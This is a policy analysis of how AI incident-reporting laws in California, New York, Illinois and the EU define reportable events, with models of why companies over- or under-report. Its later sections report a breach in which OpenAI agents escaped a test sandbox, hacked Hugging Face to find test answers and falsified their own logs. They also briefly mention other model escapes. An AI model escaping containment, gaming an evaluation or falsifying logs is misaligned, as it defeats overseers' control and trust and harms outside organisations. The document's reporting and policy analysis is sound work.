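# How legal definitions of AI incidents lead companies to report too much or too little

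## What AI laws require companies to report

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has caused harm or behaved dangerously. For most of the technology's history, this was voluntary. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) now require it of developers of the most powerful AI models, and the EU will extend the requirement to makers of AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Each law defines which incidents count, and companies use that definition to determine whether they must report an event.

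Governments want the reports partly because they may have to act on them. In the opening findings of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the legislature called timely reporting essential for authorities to learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, also includes the legislature's complaint that under voluntary disclosure some developers were not giving the public consistent or sufficient information. California's emergency office, Cal OES, repeats that complaint on the web page where it takes the reports, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

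Lawmakers also want evidence, because companies hold much of the technical knowledge about their own models. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that a government that regulates early without this knowledge may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave society exposed. They say SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing information for later policy. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The research organization GovAI wants reports to lead to investigations. According to its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned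 of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

A reporting duty has to define which events count. Developers of large models constantly see failures. A model gives a wrong answer, a user talks it into breaking its safety rules, or an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) deletes the wrong file during a test. If all of these counted, companies would file thousands of reports. It would also be unfair for a state to fine a company for not reporting an event that no law required it to report.

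The definitions consist of alternative categories, which lawyers call *limbs*, and a company must report an event that meets any one of them. Most limbs in the AI laws contain a *harm threshold*, the kind and amount of actual harm an event must cause before a company has to report it. A *risk-based trigger* is a limb that requires only evidence of increased danger, not actual harm. For example, a rule that requires chemical plants to report leaks that injure a worker has a harm threshold. Requiring them to also report a badly corroded valve that has not leaked yet would add a risk-based trigger. New York's law, as the legislature first passed it, had a risk-based trigger covering what Willkie (2025) summarized as "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

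Companies can report too little or too much under any definition. *Under-reporting* means that the authority does not learn about events it needs to know about. This can be lawful, because the events fall outside the definition, or unlawful, because a company does not meet its duty to report. *Over-reporting* means that companies report events that are not reportable, or send reports that are not useful to the authority.

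### California's four limbs

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States and the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The law applies to "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a *frontier developer*. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a *large frontier developer*.

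The reportable event is a *critical safety incident*, and the definition has four limbs:

1. Someone without authorization gains access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
2. Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
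3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside any test meant to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The second and fourth limbs both depend on another defined term. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of the things on a short list:

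- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from a combination of software to which the model did not materially contribute. It also does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

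On the natural reading of the second limb, a disaster of roughly that size has to have happened. The first and third limbs require only one injured person. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft does not meet the first limb, even if the weights are valuable or the theft leads to property damage. SB 53 has a second version of the first limb in which property damage is enough, but it belongs to the chapter that protects whistleblowers, and the reporting duty uses the narrower version. The whistleblower version covers foundation models (broadly trained, general-purpose models) whether or not they pass the 10^26 line.

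Only the fourth limb can be triggered by risk without anyone being hurt. To meet it, a model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception must occur during ordinary operation or at least outside a test designed to provoke it, and there must be a demonstrable increase in catastrophic risk. A model that deceives an outside company but leaves its own developer's controls alone does not meet this definition. The statute does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", and it sets no baseline for measuring a material increase in risk.

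A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The standard report includes the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model, and why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so the company has to do the legal classification itself. The company may amend the report later. The law encourages but does not require reports about models below the frontier.

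Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the codified text on CounselStack. The public will get an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027.

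Besides incident reports, large frontier developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can therefore learn about a danger that has not caused an incident, if the company has assessed it.

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for not reporting them. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

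### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) became law in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* identifies the California law as the model for SB 315, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds "nearly identical definitions" in all three laws. The three laws can therefore be treated as one when considering which events companies must report.

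New York and California set different reporting deadlines. In New York, a developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has, so the deadline can start running before the developer has reached a conclusion. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. New York developers report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law, according to IRMI's summary of the statute.

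New York can also impose larger fines for repeated failures, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Here too, only large frontier developers are liable. Before the amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The duties begin on January 1, 2027.

Illinois also requires companies to report within 72 hours, or within 24 when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The reporting duty starts on January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The law's main novelty is a mandatory annual audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety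 Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires one.

These laws apply to a handful of companies for now. They cover any frontier developer whose models are available to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### The European Union's serious incident

The EU's AI Act is a much wider law, and its reportable event has a different name and a different shape. Under Article 3(49), a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, is a *serious incident* if it "directly or indirectly" causes at least one of these outcomes:

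- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition has no threshold like California's 50 people or $1 billion. One death or serious harm to one person's health is enough. The third limb doesn't require physical or financial damage, so a recruitment system that unlawfully discriminates against women could meet it. But all four limbs describe something that has already happened, unlike the fourth limb in the American laws, which is based on risk. How broadly to read words such as "indirectly" and "serious" is open to interpretation, and the European Commission has published draft guidance on this.

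Two articles impose duties based on this definition. Article 73 covers *high-risk AI systems*, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The provider must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. It must do this as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete first report.

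Article 55 covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the EU's nearest equivalent of frontier models. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, so it covers more models. Providers must document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do so "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a number of days. Article 55 uses the incident definition in Article 3(49), which refers to AI *systems*, although the duty falls on providers of *models*. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* observes that the entire duty depends on that definition.

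The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Member states set the penalties for high-risk systems. The Act sets the same ceiling on fines for breaching a list of provider duties, but the list covers Article 73 only indirectly, through the duty to run a quality-management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents.

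The two duties also start years apart. Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began a year later. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice its reporting duty starts when the high-risk rules apply. Those rules were due in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

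### The duties side by side

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Penalty for not reporting | Confidentiality | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation; large frontier developers only | Exempt from public records law | January 1, 2026 |
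| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the risk is imminent | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation; large frontier developers only | Exempt from public records law | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Civil action by the attorney general alone | For audits: full report to the state, redacted summary to the public | January 1, 2028 |
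| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | Set by member states | Authorities must protect confidential information (Article 78) | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Authorities must protect confidential information (Article 78) | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

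Some of these entries may change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to parts of SB 53 every year, starting by January 1, 2027, including the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." This annual review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident," so any change to its four parts would have to come from outside this process.

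Federal action could also change what companies must report. California and New York let their offices accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. No such federal statute exists yet. Tam's *United States* describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress, some of which would make incident reporting mandatory nationwide, but none has become law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may instead challenge or override some state AI laws.

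## How a company decides whether to investigate and report

When a company finds a possible incident, it has to guess whether the authority would count the event as reportable. It then weighs the risk of a penalty for silence against the trouble that a report would bring. A simple model makes this trade-off easier to see. It is only illustrative: the maximum fines come from the laws, but nobody has measured the other quantities, and their values here are guesses. The model has four parts:

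- *q* is the probability that the authority would judge the event reportable if it knew the facts.
- *d* is the chance that the authority discovers an event the company did not report.
- *F* is the penalty for silence.
- *R* is the cost of reporting.

A company that stays silent loses q × d × F on average. If it cares only about money, it reports when that loss is greater than R. Dividing R by d × F gives the *reporting cutoff*, the lowest probability of an event being judged reportable at which the company gains by reporting it.

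Part of R is the time engineers spend reconstructing the event and lawyers spend checking the wording. The rest depends on what other people do with the information. In the R Street Institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, senior fellow Adam Thierer warns that incident reporting could lead to litigation. In the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. California and New York lower R by exempting reports from public records requests. But California's form requires a company to argue that the event it is reporting qualifies, even if the company thinks it probably doesn't.

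R should include only the costs that the company could avoid by staying silent. If a victim is about to go public anyway, bad publicity is not a cost of reporting.

### The cutoff under different fines

Suppose R is $500,000 and d is 0.1. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected penalty for silence is at most $100,000, even when the event is certainly reportable (q = 1). Reporting costs five times as much, so the company stays silent. New York's $3 million maximum for repeated violations raises the expected penalty to $300,000, which is still less than the cost of reporting. A commentary in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest".

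In the EU, a provider of general-purpose models with $20 billion in turnover can be fined up to 3 percent of that, or $600 million. The cutoff is then $500,000 divided by $60 million, or about 0.8 percent, so the company would report almost any doubtful incident.

However, authorities rarely impose maximum fines, and companies know this. If the provider expected to pay 1 percent of the EU maximum, or $6 million, it would report only events with at least an 83 percent chance of qualifying. If it expected to pay half a percent, it would report nothing. The EU prediction therefore depends heavily on how the European Commission enforces the law.

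The value of d matters as much as the fine, and it varies by event. A customer injured by an AI system can complain, but when a model deceives its developer during internal use, perhaps only a few employees know. Outsiders could find out mainly from those employees, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, lists whistleblower protections among the key instruments for transparency. In the model, if employees' willingness to speak raised d from 0.1 to 0.6, silence about a clearly reportable event would cost $600,000 on average under California's $1 million maximum, and the company would report it.

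Companies also care about their reputation. If a company with $20 billion in sales lost a thousandth of them because the public learned it had hidden an incident, it would lose $20 million. A 10 percent chance of that loss costs $2 million on average, four times the cost of reporting. This loss doesn't depend on the legal definition the way a fine does, because customers may be angry about a concealed event even if no law required a report. But a company might expect customers to forgive it or not to notice.

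Many companies want to obey the law even when breaking it would be cheaper. Their lawyers tell them what they must report, and they report it. This is probably the most important reason not to take the California result literally. But this wish to comply helps most when the law is clear. If an event has a 30 percent chance of being reportable, a company can stay silent and sincerely believe it is complying.

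### What clear and vague wording change

The definition affects the decision through q. If a law required a report whenever an AI system's failure put someone in hospital, the company could usually tell whether an event qualified, so q would be close to 0 or 1. The fourth part of the American definition requires deception that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Competent lawyers could disagree about whether an event meets this test, so many events would have a q in the middle.

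For example, suppose that a company notices 1,000 unusual events a year. Under clear wording, 10 of them have a 99 percent chance of being reportable, and the other 990 have a chance of one in a thousand. Under vague wording, 10 have a 90 percent chance, 290 have a 20 percent chance, and 700 have a chance of one in a thousand. With R and d as before, the number of reports depends on the penalty the company expects:

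| Penalty for silence | Where the figure comes from | Reporting cutoff | Reports under clear wording | Reports under vague wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Maximum in California, and in New York for a first violation | 500% (never reports) | 0 | 0 |
| $3 million | Maximum in New York for later violations | 167% (never reports) | 0 | 0 |
| $6 million | 1 percent of the EU maximum for this company | 83% | 10 | 10 |
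| $10 million | Earlier maximum in California's bill, and in New York for a first violation | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| $30 million | Earlier maximum in New York for later violations | 17% | 10 | 300 |
| $600 million | EU maximum for this company | 0.8% | 10 | 300 |

Under clear wording, once the penalty is large enough to affect the company's decision, raising it further does not change the number of reports. The company sends the same 10 whether the penalty is $6 million or $600 million. Under vague wording, raising the penalty from $10 million to $30 million produces 290 more reports, because the cutoff falls below 20 percent.

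Under vague wording, the company reports too little or too much, depending on the penalty. With a $10 million penalty, it leaves out 290 doubtful events, about 58 of which the authority would have judged reportable. The company can justify this with a *narrow reading*, interpreting or classifying an event so that it falls outside the definition. With a $30 million penalty, the authority receives those 58 reports, but also about 233 that are not reportable. This is *defensive reporting*, or over-reporting to avoid a later penalty for silence. The economist Előd Takáts has modeled how such reports dilute the useful information that banks send to governments.

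California's legislature cut the maximum fine in its bill and also limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly committee analysis. The lower maximum reduces the penalty a company risks by not reporting, and the harm requirement puts the model's q near zero for a dangerous event in which nobody gets hurt.

### Why uncertain rules can push companies either way

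The idea that vague rules can make people do too little or too much predates AI regulation. The economists Calfee and Craswell worked out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission. Later writers usually cite their journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

The working paper's example is a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad makes more money if it runs more trains or spends less on equipment that stops sparks, but both increase the risk of fire. A court will make it pay for the damage if the risk was above a legal limit. The railroad has to choose how much risk to take before it knows exactly where the court will set that limit.

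Because of this uncertainty, the railroad may escape liability even if it takes too much risk, so it has less reason to be careful. But reducing the risk also makes the railroad more likely to fall within the limit and pay nothing, which can give it a reason to be more careful than society would want.

To see which effect wins, let *B* be the railroad's benefit from taking risk, *L* the expected damage, and *π* the probability that the court holds it liable. The railroad maximizes B − πL. If it takes slightly more risk, its payoff changes by B′ − πL′ − π′L, where the primes show how fast each quantity rises with risk. At the level of risk that is best for society, an additional bit of risk brings as much benefit as damage, so B′ = L′. Substituting this gives:

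(1 − π)L′ − π′L

The railroad undercomplies if the result is positive, because it gains by taking more risk than is best for society, and overcomplies if the result is negative.

Suppose, for example, that the expected damage at the best level of risk is $1 million and rises in proportion to the risk, and that the railroad has a 50 percent chance of being liable. Cutting the risk by 1 percent from that level costs the railroad $10,000 in profit. The cut reduces the expected damage by $10,000, which saves the railroad $5,000 because it has a 50 percent chance of having to pay. If the cut also lowers its chance of liability by one percentage point, the railroad saves about $10,000 more. The total saving of about $15,000 exceeds the lost profit, so the railroad makes the cut and overcomplies. If the cut lowers the chance of liability by only 0.2 points, the total saving is about $7,000, and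 the railroad would rather take more risk.

Calfee and Craswell show that courts' errors don't cancel out even if courts are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient. When the possible limits are spread evenly around the right one, a company that must pay for all the damage can still overcomply. In their example, undercompliance is most likely when the right limit allows almost no risk.

The size of the penalty for a slight violation also matters. Calfee and Craswell compare full damages with a rule under which a company pays only for the damage above what the law allowed. Under the second rule, a company just over the limit pays almost nothing, so uncertainty leads only to undercompliance.

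The same reasoning applies when a company chooses how doubtful an event it can safely leave unreported, although their paper is not about reporting. A company that reports more doubtful events pays more in reporting costs but is less likely to be penalized. California adjusts its penalty to the severity of the violation, so a company that didn't report a borderline event would probably receive a small fine, which weakens the incentive to over-report. The incentive would be stronger if every violation carried the maximum fine.

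Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that large companies often lobby for clarity and will accept less favorable rules to get it. They explain that when a rule becomes more uncertain, a company already close to its best choice gains very little by adjusting its behavior, while the greater chance of trouble with the regulator is a direct loss. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they add that uncertainty harms companies when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement. AI companies may therefore want a clearer definition of an incident even if it makes them report more.

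*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, criticizes the older approach for leaving it so unclear how uncertainty affects compliance. It finds that lower uncertainty tends to make companies take more compliant positions, while the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. If this applies to AI incidents, companies may err on the side of reporting in a law's first years, then adopt narrower readings once their lawyers know which ones they can defend. The article suggests that a regulator can counter this decline in compliance by clarifying the law or by reminding companies that it is still ambiguous.

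### Making it worthwhile to report

The reporting model resembles the one in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), in which people who have done something harmful decide whether to admit it. The authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on those it finds responsible. Someone who confesses pays a smaller sanction *r* and avoids the examination. People confess if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

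The authority should therefore set the sanction for people who confess (r) equal to the chance of detection times the full sanction (p × s). A harmful act then costs the same on average as it did without confessions, so people are no more likely to commit it, and the authority saves money because it doesn't have to examine those who confess. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a $1 million sanction, the sanction for confessing should be $100,000. In the California example, staying silent also cost the company $100,000 on average, but it didn't report because reporting cost $500,000.

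Kaplow and Shavell also allow for mistakes. If the authority sometimes clears responsible people, they confess only when r is no more than p × s multiplied by the chance that an examination reaches the right result. That chance plays the same role as q. The authority may also punish innocent people, but under the best scheme they still don't confess, because r is higher than the penalty they expect from a mistaken finding.

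AI incident laws don't set the cost of reporting, R, this precisely. R comes from lawyers, staff time, publicity and possible lawsuits, and it can easily be too high or too low compared with the penalty for not reporting. If R is too high, companies don't report events that clearly qualify. If it is very low, a company may report an event it believes is not reportable, in case the authority disagrees. With the maximum EU fine in the example above, a 1 percent chance of disagreement would be enough reason to report.

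Another difference is that the people in Kaplow and Shavell's analysis confess to an act that carries a sanction, while a company may have an AI incident without having broken any law. A closer comparison, which Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote, is the US law on releases of hazardous substances. Under that law, failing to report a release can lead to fines or imprisonment, apart from any penalty for the release itself.

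Kaplow and Shavell also give a reason for having a threshold. Authorities have to spend money processing reports, even about minor events, so it may not be worth having people report acts whose harm is below some level. A harm threshold is a problem for AI because an event that does little harm can provide important information about a dangerous model. Kaplow and Shavell treat reports mainly as a way to save on enforcement, although they note that early warning of a toxic spill may help limit the damage.

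Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why people stay silent in practice. The penalty reduction for confessing may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty, or know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. They may also not realize what they have done, like a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated. In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell thought the incentives to report were often weak, because coming forward reduced penalties only modestly, even for people the authority might never have caught.

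Raising the penalty for not reporting and lowering the cost of reporting both lower the cutoff, but they have different side effects. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They warn that a voluntary system meant for learning from incidents won't work if reporters fear that the regulator who receives their reports will fine them. They write that few systems try to serve both learning and punishment because the two goals often require opposite designs. A safe harbor, which protects companies that report in good faith from some penalties or uses of the report, would lower R without raising F.

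### The decision to investigate

A company often starts with ambiguous evidence, such as an alert from a monitoring system or a log showing that an agent contacted an unfamiliar server. Someone has to decide whether to spend a week finding out why it happened. This decision comes before the classification discussed so far, which assumes the company already knows what happened.

The law can discourage this investigation. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, but SB 53 doesn't define discovery or specify how much a company has to know. If a company fixes the fault and closes the file without asking whether the model was deceiving anyone, it may be able to claim that it never discovered an incident. A court might reject this excuse if the company had deliberately avoided finding out.

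Suppose that an investigation would cost $200,000 and has a 30 percent chance of showing that the event is certainly reportable. Fines are at the EU maximum in the example, so the company would report whatever it found, at a cost of $500,000. On average, investigating would cost $350,000, which is the $200,000 for the work plus 30 percent of $500,000. If the duty to report starts only on discovery, the company faces no penalty for not investigating. Raising the fine for not reporting doesn't help, because the company can avoid it by never learning enough to have a duty.

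The result changes if the law also penalizes a company for missing what a reasonable investigation would have found. With the same numbers, ignoring the alert would cost 0.3 × 0.1 × $600 million, or $18 million on average. Investigating would be much cheaper than that, and also cheaper than reporting immediately without knowing what happened, which would cost $500,000. But if the maximum fine is $1 million, ignoring the alert costs only $30,000 on average, and the company still has no financial reason to investigate.

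New York's law leaves companies less room to avoid discovering an incident, because a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to start the deadline. But a company might still avoid collecting the evidence that would justify such a belief. The shorter deadline also forces companies to classify events while they know less about them, so in more cases they will be unsure whether an event must be reported.

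Arnold and Llerena see a related problem in how reporting laws define incidents. A company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk to the public without getting more information. Governments want incident reports because they need that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to begin only once the company has it. If the company doesn't investigate, it remains too uncertain to report.

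They also argue that if a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum requirements for that assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. Careful companies would then report more of their own problems to the government than careless ones.

SB 53's rule on internal use is open to this criticism, because it requires large frontier developers to submit only a summary of "any assessment" of the risk. A company that hasn't assessed the risk has nothing to summarize, and one that has assessed it superficially can send a reassuring summary.

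The law contains a partial safeguard. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's bill analysis lists failure to comply with the framework as a violation that can lead to a fine. A company that promises in its framework to investigate certain alerts and then ignores them is therefore breaking the law even if it never discovers an incident. But because the company writes the framework itself, it can promise to investigate fewer alerts.

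Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company can't reduce what it has to report by examining its models less carefully. For example, a law could require developers to test each model for certain dangerous behaviors before using it widely inside the company, and to keep logs of what its agents do. They also suggest letting companies anonymize and combine some reports, so that governments get the information without punishing the companies that looked for problems.

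Companies have reasons to investigate that don't depend on reporting laws. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may do it again, so its developer has good reason to find out why it happened. These reasons are strongest when a fault threatens the product or the company's own systems, and weaker when engineers can stop the behavior without understanding it or when the danger would fall mostly on other people. Minimum requirements matter most in those weaker cases, but a company could still meet them with a poor assessment. Someone outside the company would have to check the work, as independent auditors may be able to do under Illinois's law from 2028.

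## High harm thresholds and the unreported Hugging Face breach

Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control and destroys a payments company's records, costing the company $900 million. If nobody is hurt, none of the three harm-based parts of California's definition would require the developer to report the incident. The developer would have to file a report within 15 days if the model had instead broken one warehouse worker's arm.

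Lowering the threshold in the catastrophic risk part of the definition from $1 billion to $500 million would include the payments company's loss. But the parts on stolen weights and loss of control cover only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so financial loss alone doesn't qualify, however large it is. The type of harm a threshold counts can therefore exclude as many events as the amount of harm it requires.

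AI agents work through computers, so the first things they damage are usually data, accounts and servers. An agent can break into a company, read its confidential files and lock out its staff without injuring anyone. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same gap.

### How the public learned about the breach

Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's testing.

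On July 21, OpenAI announced that the attack came from agents running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and on a more capable, unreleased model. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, in a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Without being told to, the agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

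About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. So some officials knew about the breach, but the public depended on what the two companies chose to publish.

In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the breach. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had given the investigators access voluntarily and limited what they could examine. They looked at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation of the breach had worked.

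In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

### The breach under the three harm limbs

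The breach doesn't meet the part of the definition that covers stolen weights. The agents were looking for test answers, and none of the public accounts describes them taking the weights of a frontier model. The state's complaint alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Even if that access had extended to model weights, the breach still wouldn't qualify, because nobody died or was injured as a result.

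The breach comes closer to meeting the limb on catastrophic risk, but the harm was far too small. The agents' behavior matches two items on that limb's list, because they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited and note that there was no physical injury. In November, the law firm Baker Botts wrote in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading AI companies had recently disclosed had caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

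OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Lawyers could dispute whether this was also "loss of control" under SB 53, but the incident wouldn't be reportable under that provision either way, because it requires death or bodily injury and nobody was hurt.

KQED gave a different reason why the breach was not reportable, writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies only to the deception limb of the incident definition, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that deception. If an agent had escaped from the same test and injured someone, OpenAI would have had to report it under the loss-of-control limb. The breach could plausibly have met only the deception limb, which doesn't require an injury.

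The state concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. At an August 10 hearing on the breach held by the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Snow's testimony doesn't bind a court, and the attorney general decides whether to sue for a penalty. But other companies can infer from the testimony how the authority would treat a similar breach. A company that has one can reasonably assume that the chance of the authority judging it reportable is close to zero. Suppose the company puts this chance at 2 percent and the chance that the state finds out at 10 percent. Even under the $10 million maximum fine that the legislature dropped from the bill, the expected fine for staying silent would be only $20,000. Raising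 the fine would therefore do little to get companies to report events that the definition leaves out.

### Other incidents outside the law

The day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Meta disclosed a similar incident. In early September, Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident, which the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

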